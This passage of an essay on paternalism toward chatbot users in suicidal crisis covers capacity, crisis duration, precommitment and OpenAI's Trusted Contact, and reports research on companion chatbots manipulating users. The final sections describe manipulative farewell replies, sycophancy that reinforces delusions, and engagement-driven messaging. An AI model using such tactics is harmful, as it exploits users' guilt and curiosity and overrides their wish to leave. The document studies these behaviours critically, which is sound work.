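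Someone can have suicidal thoughts and still have all four abilities. Ruth might say that she knows what a crisis line does, accepts that she is at some risk, called one last year and felt worse afterwards, and would rather wait for her sister to wake up. Her decision is reasoned, even if it may be wrong. When Grisso and Appelbaum tested hospital patients in the 1990s, most of those with depression performed adequately. Suicidal thoughts also don't amount to a decision to die. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* reports that only about a third of people who contemplate suicide make an attempt, and that those who do may still feel torn.

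Appreciation is probably the ability that despair damages most. A depressed person may understand that most crises pass and still be certain that hers won't. Even a psychiatrist in the same room can struggle to tell that apart from ordinary pessimism. Software that scans a transcript is much worse placed, because nobody has asked the user the relevant questions. An operator can therefore rarely say that it has found incapacity, only that it has found signs of risk.

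Risk can be a reason to intervene even when someone may be able to make their own decisions. In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 1983 lets hospitals detain people because of a mental disorder and the risk it poses, without first showing that they lack the capacity to decide. But a chatbot operator that acts on risk alone should admit that it may be overriding someone who has that capacity.

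### Why childhood changes the argument

A child's choices start with less protection than an adult's. The usual argument, as the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* describes it, is that children lack the developed capacities and experience that meaningful choices require. A parent can therefore set a limit, such as a fifteen-year-old's bedtime, before anything has gone wrong and keep it for years, regardless of what the child types to a chatbot on a given evening.

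Immaturity is a weaker argument for imposing limits on older teenagers than on young children. In *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions*, Weithorn and Campbell (1982) gave 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 hypothetical medical dilemmas. The 14-year-olds generally reasoned as well as the adults. They were calm and the dilemmas were not their own, so the result may not hold for a teenager in crisis. But it still suggests that adults should listen to a fifteen-year-old's objections to a lockout, even if she does not get the final say.

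A better reason to treat her differently is that other people are already responsible for her. If her chatbot stops at midnight, there is usually a parent in the house who can look in on her, while an adult who lives alone may have nobody. This reason doesn't hold if she is afraid of that parent.

### How long a suicidal crisis lasts

A short compulsory delay makes most sense when the danger is also short. The classic evidence is *Where Are They Now?* (1978), in which the psychologist Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. After an average of more than 26 years, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. This is evidence against the assumption, which many people had made, that anyone stopped at the bridge would go somewhere else to attempt suicide.

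It does not show how many of the 515 would have turned back by themselves. Another person had also reached them and held on, so they had met more than an obstacle. Their later lives suggest that intervening was good for them, but don't settle the argument about consent. Arneson points out that soft paternalism depends on the quality of the choice when the person made it, which later approval can't change.

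The risk of suicide continues after a crisis ends. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed patients for 37 years and found that deaths by suicide kept accumulating throughout, though the danger seems to be greatest in the first months and years. A pause might get someone through a night, but it would not reduce the risk in the months that follow.

Simon, Swann and colleagues (2001), in *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters*, asked 153 people aged 13 to 34 who had nearly died in a suicide attempt how quickly they had acted. About 24% said less than five minutes had passed between the decision and the attempt. Another 47% said an hour or less, according to *When?*, a summary from Harvard's Means Matter project.

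For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. Thirty-nine (47.6%) said the first suicidal thought of that episode came ten minutes or less before the attempt, and 61 (74.4%) said they made the decision ten minutes or less before it. A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for at least a day, and patients whose crisis had lasted more than ten minutes reported a stronger intent to die. ScienceAlert describes a study with a similar split, in which most people who had attempted suicide had contemplated it either for less than five minutes or for more than three hours.

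All these figures depend on survivors' memories. Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that survivors may play down or exaggerate what they did, and that the last hours of people who die may be different. Their sample was small, and two-thirds of the patients had made an earlier attempt, so a suicidal thought that seemed new that day may have been an old one returning.

Anestis, Soberay and colleagues (2014) almost entirely reject the idea that people attempt suicide suddenly. They argue that suicide is too frightening and painful to attempt without forethought, and their pooled analysis found only a small link between an impulsive personality and suicidal behaviour. The Innsbruck results partly support this, since impulsive patients were no more likely than others to report a short crisis. Simon and colleagues found that the quickest attempts were less common among people who were depressed.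 The most likely way to reconcile these findings is that many people live with suicidal thoughts for months or years and then decide quickly. In that case, an operator might see warnings long before the final decision but have only minutes to act after it.

The findings of California's AB 1988 rely on the brevity of suicidal crises. If a reviewer took an hour to read the conversation, starting when the person decided to attempt suicide, the review would come too late for about 71% of the people Simon and colleagues studied. An automatic pause like the bill's is faster, but a message has to trigger it, and someone who decides and acts within five minutes may not type one.

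The Innsbruck interviews also give reason for caution about pauses. Most patients were alone when they made the decision, yet 63 of the 82 had some contact with another person during the crisis, mostly by telephone with a partner, relative or friend. Sixteen said they wanted to die, and 25 more hinted at it. Deisenhammer and colleagues suggest that talking to someone familiar and trustworthy may distract a person until the worst has passed. Their study can't show how often that works, because anyone whom a conversation had kept from an attempt would not have been in the hospital. Public knowledge of chatbots has the same bias, because a conversation that preceded a death may end up in court records, while one that helped someone through a crisis usually leaves no public record.

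### From barriers to pauses

Physical barriers provide the best evidence that an imposed obstacle can save lives. Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Structural Interventions at Suicide Hotspots*, pooled nine studies of barriers and similar structures. Deaths at the protected sites fell by 86%. Deaths of the same kind at nearby sites rose by 44%, but these had been much less common to begin with, so the total across the study areas fell by 28%. The rise at nearby sites is an example of displacement, in which people who lose access to one place, product or activity move to another.

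Pirkis, Too and colleagues (2015) reviewed a wider set of measures in *Interventions to Reduce Suicides at Suicide Hotspots*. Restricting access was associated with a fall of about 91% in deaths at the sites. Measures that encouraged people to seek help, such as signs and crisis telephones, were associated with a fall of about 51%, and measures that made it more likely that someone else would step in were associated with a fall of about 47%. The last two figures rest on fewer studies, and some sites introduced several measures together. Authorities also tend to act after an unusually bad period, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Still, barriers were the most effective measure, and signs seem to have done some good even though people could ignore them.

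Comparing a chatbot pause to a bridge barrier is reasonable when the conversation is dangerous, as it is if the chatbot has spent an hour agreeing with Ruth that nothing will improve. But a barrier takes away a means of death, and the conversation that a pause takes away may be the only support the person has. If Ruth has been slowly calming down, a pause is more like cutting off the crisis telephone on the bridge.

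The operator has every word the chatbot wrote to Ruth but can't know what she is thinking, so it can better judge whether its product is doing harm than whether she is about to harm herself. Harmful replies are a much stronger reason for a pause than one despairing sentence from Ruth, and by stopping them the operator corrects its own conduct as well as restricting hers.

A barrier also applies to everyone equally, whatever they have or haven't said, and people out for a walk lose only part of the view. A pause applies to people because of what they disclosed, which gives them a reason to disclose less next time.

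Displacement is also likely to be easier with chatbots than with bridges. Getting to another bridge takes time, during which a crisis may ease, but Ruth could open a second chatbot in seconds. Switching might still leave her better off if the first chatbot was doing harm, or worse off if the second had weaker safeguards. The bridge studies can't show which is more likely.

Seiden's follow-up supports connecting Ruth with a person more than it supports showing her a blank screen. If the operator ended the chatbot's replies and a trained counsellor took over the conversation at once, she would still have someone to talk to. This would cost much more than a timer, and she might refuse to talk to the counsellor.

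### When "vulnerable" becomes a reason not to listen

Many disability advocates and users of mental health services distrust this line of argument because they have seen what can happen to people who are described as vulnerable. Staff may say that a person who refuses help lacks insight into her illness, or record her anger at being locked in as a symptom. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. People with psychiatric diagnoses have particular reason to fear this, since others may treat the diagnosis as grounds for doubting whatever they say.

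The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), which organisations of psychiatric service users helped to shape, gives this complaint a legal basis. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and says that a disability never justifies taking away someone's liberty. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention went further by rejecting tests of decision-making ability as a ground for denying people legal capacity. This position conflicts with common uses of the test that Appelbaum and Grisso described. The committee wanted states to help people make their own decisions. Where nobody can establish what a person wants, it wanted states to follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than someone else's view of her best interests.

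Some psychiatrists think the committee went too far. Freeman and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights*, argued that a ban on deciding for others even in extreme cases would damage some people's health or lead to their deaths. Someone in an acute psychosis may express a preference that would horrify her a week later, and obeying it may not respect her.

The advocates have a stronger argument about the label itself, since calling a user vulnerable does not show that she is unable to make decisions. An isolated man who uses a wheelchair and talks to a companion chatbot every evening may be vulnerable and still able to decide when to stop. If an operator locked him out after a remark for which it would have given another user only a phone number to call, it would be treating his disability as evidence that he cannot make decisions.

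Feinberg's argument holds without the label, because the finality of death is a reason to stop anyone for long enough to ask what is happening. But whoever asks has to be willing to believe the answer. If Ruth tells a reviewer that she was exhausted, that she has no plan to hurt herself and that her sister is now awake and sitting with her, the reviewer may reasonably check, but he should not count her wish to be left alone as another sign of danger.

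## The case for limits that users agree to in advance

The reviewer has to guess how much weight to give what Ruth tells him at two in the morning. He would have to guess less if she had said, on a calmer day, what she wanted to happen on a night like this. Precommitment means setting a limit or giving permission in advance to bind one's later self. The standard example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. The crew keep rowing when he begs, and the ship passes safely.

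The crew restrain Ulysses more forcefully than any chatbot could restrain Ruth, yet it is hard to accuse them of paternalism, because they are following his orders. In Groll's view, a competent adult can authorise others to act for her good, and Ulysses has done so explicitly. If Ruth had done the same, an operator that contacted her sister would be carrying out her decision.

### Why the earlier decision should prevail

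Ulysses orders his crew to keep him tied to the mast, then later orders them to untie him. A person's latest decision normally replaces earlier ones. If Ruth books a holiday in March and cancels it in May, the cancellation stands. Defenders of precommitment have to explain why the crew should follow Ulysses's first order instead of his second.

One explanation is that the earlier Ulysses could think clearly and the later one couldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* uses the term "precedent autonomy" for the idea that other people can still respect a patient's autonomy when she can no longer decide, by carrying out a decision she made earlier for that situation. The argument fails if the later self still has the capacity to decide, and a chatbot operator can rarely rule that out.

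Another view gives a person's long-term values priority over the ones she holds when ill, even if she still has the capacity to decide. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, mention it among several proposed models, including one that would intervene on the basis of risk alone. These models allow earlier intervention, but they also make it easier to hold someone to a commitment she has sincerely given up. For example, a woman who leaves her church at forty is also abandoning long-held values, and nobody should hold her to a promise she made at twenty.

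The explanation that best fits Ulysses is that he foresaw his own objection. He told the crew that he would beg and that they should ignore him, so they learn nothing new when he begs. If the ship caught fire and he shouted to be released, they should untie him, because he never agreed to stay tied up in a fire. On this account, a precommitment is binding only in situations the person had in mind. A vague request like "stop me if I'm in a bad way" therefore carries much less weight than a specific one like "tell my sister if I talk about suicide."

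A person's earlier wishes have the weakest claim when she will never return to the state of mind in which she formed them. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* recounts a dispute between the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser about Margo, a cheerful woman with Alzheimer's disease. Margo had earlier written a directive refusing life-sustaining treatment once she could no longer recognise her loved ones, and she now has pneumonia. Dworkin thinks the directive should govern, while Dresser gives more weight to Margo's present interests. Gligorov and Vitrano (2011) argue that earlier wishes may become obsolete when illness has greatly changed someone's psychology and she cannot regain her autonomy.

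Ruth's case is easier than Margo's because a crisis usually passes. If the operator alerts Ruth's sister tonight and Ruth is furious about it next week, she can cancel the arrangement, which Margo could never do. The justification for the alert is Ruth's earlier consent, so Arneson's point that later approval can't justify an interference doesn't apply.

### Conditions for a valid binding

In psychiatry, a self-binding directive is a document in which a person consents in advance to hospital admission or treatment that she expects to refuse when she is ill. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares the law in three countries, of which only the Netherlands explicitly provides for such directives. Dutch law requires the writer to be at least 16 and to have mental capacity, which an independent physician must assess. The directive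 must describe the compulsory treatment and the circumstances that call for it, set a maximum duration, and state when treatment must stop.

The capacity check protects someone who signs while ill. A specific trigger keeps doctors or relatives from invoking the document whenever she is difficult, and the time limit prevents one bad week from leading to months of limits.

The right to revoke is harder to design. A person who can never cancel is bound by an old decision, but if she can cancel in the middle of a crisis, the directive doesn't bind her at all. One solution is to let her revoke it freely while she has capacity. Another is to accept a cancellation at any time but delay its effect.

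These safeguards also take time. Scholten and colleagues report that legal authorisation for compulsory treatment under a Dutch directive can take more than four weeks. Many of the suicidal crises that Deisenhammer and colleagues studied in Innsbruck lasted only minutes, so a chatbot operator would have to do nearly all of its checking when the user signs up.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

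People with bipolar disorder are well placed to judge self-binding, since many have been through several episodes and recovered each time. In a 2017 survey of the charity Bipolar UK's mailing list, 77% of the 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis thought it was a good idea for people to state that they wanted their advance care plan respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode.

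Gergel and colleagues analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave. Of these, 463 (82%) were in favour, and 411 of those supporters (89%) explained that illness distorts their thinking or decisions. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. One respondent who already had such an arrangement wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Most of the 565 had been in hospital for their mental health, and about a third had been detained. Supporters were somewhat more likely than opponents to have been detained (36% compared with 25%), so the support came partly from people who had experienced compulsion.

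Sixty-five people rejected the idea. About half of them raised practical worries, such as a plan going out of date, and 40% said their thinking during illness was valid. One person valued mania as happy and productive and expected a psychiatrist to press to treat it anyway. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." These answers are a good reason to make self-binding optional, but they don't count against offering it to the other respondents.

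The headline figure probably overstates support among everyone with the condition. Only about 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey or a parallel one for carers, and people interested in planning ahead were more likely to reply. The question also began with "Some people think", followed by the favourable view. Many respondents knew from experience what their episodes were like, but a chatbot user in a first crisis has no such experience to plan from.

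### Whether advance plans reduce compulsion

Most trials have tested a looser kind of document, an advance statement, which records what a patient would like to happen in a crisis. *Interventions to reduce compulsory psychiatric admissions* (de Jong, Kamperman and colleagues, 2016) pooled the randomised trials and found that advance statements cut the risk of compulsory admission by 23%. It found no such reduction from community treatment orders, which legally require people to accept treatment outside hospital. A later analysis by Emma Molyneux and colleagues, summarised in *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia*, put the reduction from advance statements at 25%.

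A French team led by Aurélie Tinland ran one of the larger trials, *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (2022). It enrolled 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had had a compulsory admission in the past year. The team invited half of them to write a directive with help from a trained peer worker, who could also help them share it with relatives and psychiatrists. Over the next twelve months, 27.0% of that group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the others. The overall rate of admission did not differ significantly, so some people may have gone into hospital willingly when doctors would otherwise have forced them.

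*Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* notes, however, that a multicentre study could not replicate an early success with joint crisis plans, which patients write with their clinicians. The plans behind the 25% figure had no legal force, so the benefit can't have come from binding anyone. It may have come from the conversation in which a patient and someone she trusted worked out what a crisis looks like and what helps. A form in a chatbot's settings menu would reproduce very little of that conversation.

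### Limits people set on their own phones

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021; published in the American Economic Review in 2022) reports a direct experiment on limits for overuse, as opposed to crisis. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020 and followed them for twelve weeks. All of them installed an app that recorded their screen time, and a randomly chosen group could also use it to set a daily limit for each app on their phones.

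These limits were stricter than the ones built into most phones, and changes to them took effect only the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Participants who wanted more time usually had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, though some could extend it at once and others couldn't extend it at all. Participants could also abandon the limits permanently, but only about 4% did. With a design like this, Ruth could cancel her midnight cut-off at any time, but the change would take effect the next day. That would bind her far more than a setting she can switch off at midnight, but far less than one that only a parent can change.

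At some point, about 89% of the group set limits tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. On average they spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the six apps the study focused on, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, a fall of 16% relative to the control group. They also reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep to their phones. The researchers found no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

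About half of the time saved went to other apps on the same phone. A user who limits one chatbot could similarly move to another, although the limit might still help if she had chosen the product she found hardest to stop using.

The results also show that people's stated interest poorly predicts what they will do. Before the experiment, only 23% of participants said they were moderately or very interested in limiting their app use. But Allcott and colleagues then asked them in surveys how much they would ideally use each app and walked them through setting limits to match. The researchers suspect that merely making the limits available would have had a smaller effect. The participants were also volunteers who had agreed to have their phone use tracked.

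### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI's Trusted Contact applies precommitment to suicidal crises. The table shows whether Ruth can decline each step at the time, assuming she nominates her sister.

| Step | What happens | Offered or imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Ruth names one adult in her settings and supplies an email address | Offered |
| Acceptance | The sister receives an explanation of the role and has a week to accept | Offered to the sister |
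| Detection | Automated systems look for signs of a serious safety concern | Imposed, with earlier consent |
| Warning | ChatGPT tells Ruth that it may notify her sister and suggests ways to start the conversation herself | The notice is automatic; the suggestions are offered |
| Human review | Trained reviewers read the conversation and judge how serious it is | Imposed, with earlier consent |
| Alert | The sister receives a short message asking her to check in | Imposed, with earlier consent |
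| Revocation | Ruth or her sister ends the arrangement | Offered to both |

A sample alert published by OpenAI tells the contact that the person discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and that the system may have misread the conversation. It adds that the contact is not responsible for keeping the person safe, and advises calling emergency services or a crisis line if the contact is worried about immediate danger.

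This arrangement is loose by Dutch standards, since nobody checks that Ruth has capacity when she signs up. That seems acceptable, because on Feinberg's sliding scale a message to the sister she chose as her contact requires much less proof of sound judgement than weeks in a hospital. The bigger problem is that OpenAI sets the trigger. Ruth can't ask for an alert when she is still typing at three in the morning for the third night in a row, even if she knows that her bad spells begin this way. OpenAI's launch post also referred to self-harm, while its help page referred to suicide, so someone who hurts herself without wanting to die can't tell from them whether her contact would be alerted.

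It is also unclear whether Ruth could stop the alert by removing her sister during the review that follows the warning, because neither the launch post nor the help page explains this. If she could, the alert would be closer to an offer that she has to act quickly to refuse. If she couldn't, it would be an imposed intervention that rests on her earlier consent. Either design is defensible, but she can't properly agree to one without knowing which it is.

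An easy exit might make the feature more useful overall if people are more willing to accept a limit they know they can escape. The phone experiment gives some support to this, since so few participants opted out permanently.

### People who never set a limit

The users who most need a precommitment may be the least likely to make one. Ulysses could prepare for the Sirens because he knew about them in advance, but a user who doesn't expect a crisis has no reason to prepare for one, and a user already in a crisis may not want anyone to know.

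Trusted Contact doesn't help users who have never heard of it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), published four months after the launch, the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee looked into how users learn about the feature. Chatterjee used ChatGPT and had never seen a notice about it, and neither had an editor or several other users. A colleague, Megan Lim, then opened a new account. The app asked Lim to choose a voice but did not mention Trusted Contact. When Lim asked about it aloud, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app. It didn't confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee corrected it.

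OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work with ChatGPT's voice mode, which may explain the first answer but not why the feature went unmentioned at sign-up. It also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to people who type about suicidal thoughts and significant distress. That would reach some of the right users, but at a bad time to set it up. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, found the setup quite simple but thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. The contact also has to accept before the feature works, so a user who nominates a sister at two in the morning might have to wait until she wakes up.

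A company spokesperson described adoption as "good" but gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many users the feature covers. As a rough guide to what is achievable, *Advance decision-making in mental health* reports that about 30% to 50% of eligible people complete an advance document for psychiatric care in research settings, and that more do so with personal help than with written information. A feature that users have to find in a menu will probably do worse, because the people in those studies had a diagnosis and a research team asking them. Even at 50% adoption, OpenAI would have nobody to notify for half of the users in a suicidal crisis.

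### Asking everyone at sign-up

The obvious reply is to ask everyone, which doesn't single anybody out as unwell. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency, and NPR's report compares this to listing an emergency contact at a doctor's office. An operator could require an answer and accept "no", which would be one of Thaler and Sunstein's substitutes for a default. This would impose a duty on the company and take the user a few seconds.

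The phone experiment suggests that such a question could lead many users to nominate someone, because most participants set limits once someone walked them through it, including many who had shown little interest. But naming a sister as a contact is a bigger step than limiting Instagram. New users also tend to hurry through sign-up screens, and people who already have accounts would see the question only if the operator showed it to them separately. OpenAI could settle much of this by showing the question to a random half of new users and publishing how many nominated someone, how many contacts accepted and how many users later removed them.

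Asking early has its own problems. The people Scholten and colleagues studied worried that relatives might pressure someone writing a directive and that its contents would go out of date. A controlling boyfriend could insist that his girlfriend name him as her contact, and an alert would then tell him that she had been confiding in a chatbot about suicide. A divorced man might forget that he had nominated his former wife. A yearly reminder that the user can answer privately would help more with outdated choices than with pressure from others.

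Some people will say no however well the operator asks. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and she doubted that a chatbot could talk them out of that belief. Sophie Rottenberg hid the depth of her distress from the people closest to her and might not have named any of them as a contact. Whiteside's focus groups did want a feature like this, but their members already attended peer support groups and knew how much another person could help.

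Other users would nominate a contact if they had someone to name. A widow who talks to a chatbot every evening because her friends have died may be willing to plan ahead. OpenAI accepts only an individual adult who agrees to the role, so she would need an alternative, such as a volunteer service that could act as her contact. Until an operator offers one, it can't infer from her lack of a contact whether she would want help.

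## The case for changing the chatbot instead of interrupting the user

Hotline links, lockouts and trusted contacts are used only once a user seems to be in trouble, and some researchers and campaigners think that is too late. By then, a chatbot may have spent three hours agreeing with a user that her sister despises her, and asking another question whenever she started to end the conversation. They think the operator should first stop the chatbot from behaving that way, and only then consider whether to interrupt the user.

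Oduro (2026) argues for a version of this position in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, written for the research institute Data & Society. Oduro wants American states to restrict designs that encourage dependence, including those that discourage people from leaving or keep them returning to the same painful subject. Oduro would consider a chatbot unsafe if it reinforced delusions or thoughts of self-harm, however well it held people's attention. State bills typically limit chatbot design only for minors, but Oduro would apply the limits to users of every age.

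Other campaigners prefer a general duty to a list of forbidden features. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to impose a duty of care, which would require chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors and to publish the results of safety tests. Such a duty could cover harmful features legislators haven't anticipated, though companies would find it harder to know in advance what the law requires. The group argues companies can't be left to police themselves because they profit from engagement. It cites leaked documents showing that Meta trained chatbots to message users first to bring more of them back. Weiner (2026), in *Kids' AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, agrees that safer design is the right goal but thinks privacy rules and large fines are needed sooner to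 change companies' business models.

Flattery is especially worrying when a user is losing touch with reality. *Technological folie à deux* describes a feedback loop between users' biases and a chatbot's tendencies, such as role-playing and telling people what they want to hear (sycophancy). A time limit would end one conversation with the sleepless man who feels invincible, but the chatbot could agree with him again the next day.

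There is some evidence that a chatbot's behaviour matters separately from the time people spend with it. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Of these, 54% said that a chatbot had normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. The figure was 44% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 67% among people with them, and 90% among the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. How often people used chatbots had almost no relation to whether they reported these problems. If that is right, a daily time limit would not target the problem well. However, the survey relied on people's memories, and those who were more unwell may have raised subjects that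 chatbots handle badly.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Goodbyes are useful to study because the user has just said she wants to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how often users say goodbye. They found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

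They then audited six companion apps. For each app, GPT-4o posed as a user 200 times, exchanging four messages with a chatbot before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers judged the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Some protested that the user was leaving too soon, while others implied that the chatbot would suffer or described holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none, so a companion app can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulating the user.

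De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the companies intended this behaviour or it emerged from training. The distinction might not matter much under a duty of care, since a company could test its chatbot's farewells as easily as the researchers did.

In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot the researchers had built, then said goodbye. The chatbot sent each person either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random, and the person could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. The table's last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

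| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
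| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The hint worked best, and De Freitas and colleagues report a 14-fold increase in messages. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for it, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and about three-quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite to the software. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

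In absolute terms the effect was small, since even the hint kept people chatting for only about 80 extra seconds on average. The experiments show that a chatbot can delay an exit, but they didn't measure whether anyone came back the next day, so they don't show that it can create dependence. The participants were paid volunteers talking to an unfamiliar chatbot, and someone who has confided in a companion for months may find it harder to leave.

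Competition between apps probably won't remove the hint, the most effective tactic, which strengthens the case for a legal rule. People who read the hint were no more likely to say they would quit than people who read the neutral farewell, so a company that used it would keep users for longer with little apparent risk of driving them away.

### How freely the user is choosing to stay

Suppose Ruth wrote at one o'clock that she was going to bed, the chatbot replied that it had been meaning to tell her something, and she was still typing at two. Her goodbye is better evidence of what she wants than her continued typing, which opponents of lockouts say an operator should respect as her choice.

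On Feinberg's account, Ruth's choice to stay was less than fully voluntary if she stayed for a revelation that didn't exist, because she was mistaken about the facts. The reply is also a clear case of what Hausman and Welch feared from nudges, since it used her curiosity to keep her there without giving her a reason to stay. The company was influencing the conversation before anyone thought of interrupting it, so leaving it alone would not have left Ruth free of influence.

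This weakens one objection to locking users out but doesn't justify doing it. If the chatbot kept Ruth up by resisting her goodbye, the obvious remedy is to have it say goodnight. The operator would also have little justification for locking her out at 2 a.m. for staying up, because its own product talked her out of going to bed an hour earlier.

The audit also doesn't show that people who keep talking have generally been manipulated into it. Most of the replies let the user leave, and the audit covered companion apps, not general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some people stay because the conversation is helping them. An operator that treated every wish to continue as the result of manipulation would dismiss what users say about themselves, which disability advocates already object to.

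### Users who want warmth or flattery

Supporters of safer design present it as a restriction on companies. Ruth could still type as long as she liked, and no stranger would read her words. The operator wouldn't have to work out whether she was in danger, because the chatbot would behave the same way towards everyone. Consumer law offers a precedent, since according to *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, a companion that pressured people to act against their own interests would conflict with existing protections against undue influence.

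The claim holds up well for manipulative farewells, since a user who wants to leave loses nothing when the chatbot lets her. It is mostly right about flattery too. About 74% of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed had received sycophantic replies, and they rejected sycophancy more firmly than any other behaviour. They also rated seven qualities of a chatbot's replies, scoring honesty about its uncertainty and limits highest and emotional warmth lowest.

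Even so, warmth scored 3.99 out of 5. Most people who had experienced it wanted it, and those who reported more of it also reported better outcomes. A rule that made chatbots cold to stop them from flattering people would therefore take away something users value.

The loss is most obvious to people who already have a companion. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a user who complained to a chatbot that it no longer sent gifts, flowers and poems. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, users described an update that left their accounts and chat histories intact but changed the personality by which they recognised their companion. A company that makes such a change for safety has imposed an intervention on users if they can't decline it. It may also be acting paternalistically in Shiffrin's sense if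 it makes the change because it thinks it knows better than users what kind of companion is good for them.

So safer design restricts the user as well as the company when the user wants the behaviour it removes. A widower who knows that his companion chatbot praises everyone, and enjoys it anyway, has made a choice that Feinberg would protect. A man who takes the same praise as proof that he is a prophet is mistaken about a fact, and a soft paternalist could stop the chatbot from agreeing with him. Adults have a stronger claim than children to choose a warm or even flattering tone, and an operator could respect both judgements by letting adults do so while never letting the chatbot endorse a delusion.

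### What randomised trials show about dependence

Letting adults choose a warm companion would be harder to defend if warmth itself made people dependent. A large trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI bears on that question, though it is easy to misread. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a voice designed to be more emotionally engaging, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject the person liked. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

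The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever group they were in.

An earlier version, from March 2025, reported some benefits of voice over text after adjusting for time spent chatting. But people assigned to the engaging voice talked for about 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Adjusting for something the assignment changed can distort a randomised comparison, which is a good reason to rely on the revised result.

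The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is a correlation, because the researchers didn't control how long participants talked beyond the daily minimum. Heavy use might have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier might have talked more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't rule out the effect of later events, such as a breakup in the second week that increased both loneliness and chatbot use. OpenAI also says the study can't establish that longer use caused the harm. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

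The trial therefore gives little support to time limits. It also gives little support to the idea that an emotionally engaging style makes people dependent, at least for most adults over a month of light use. The average participant talked for about five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, so both results are weak evidence about Ruth's three-hour session. The trial didn't test flattery or manipulative farewells.

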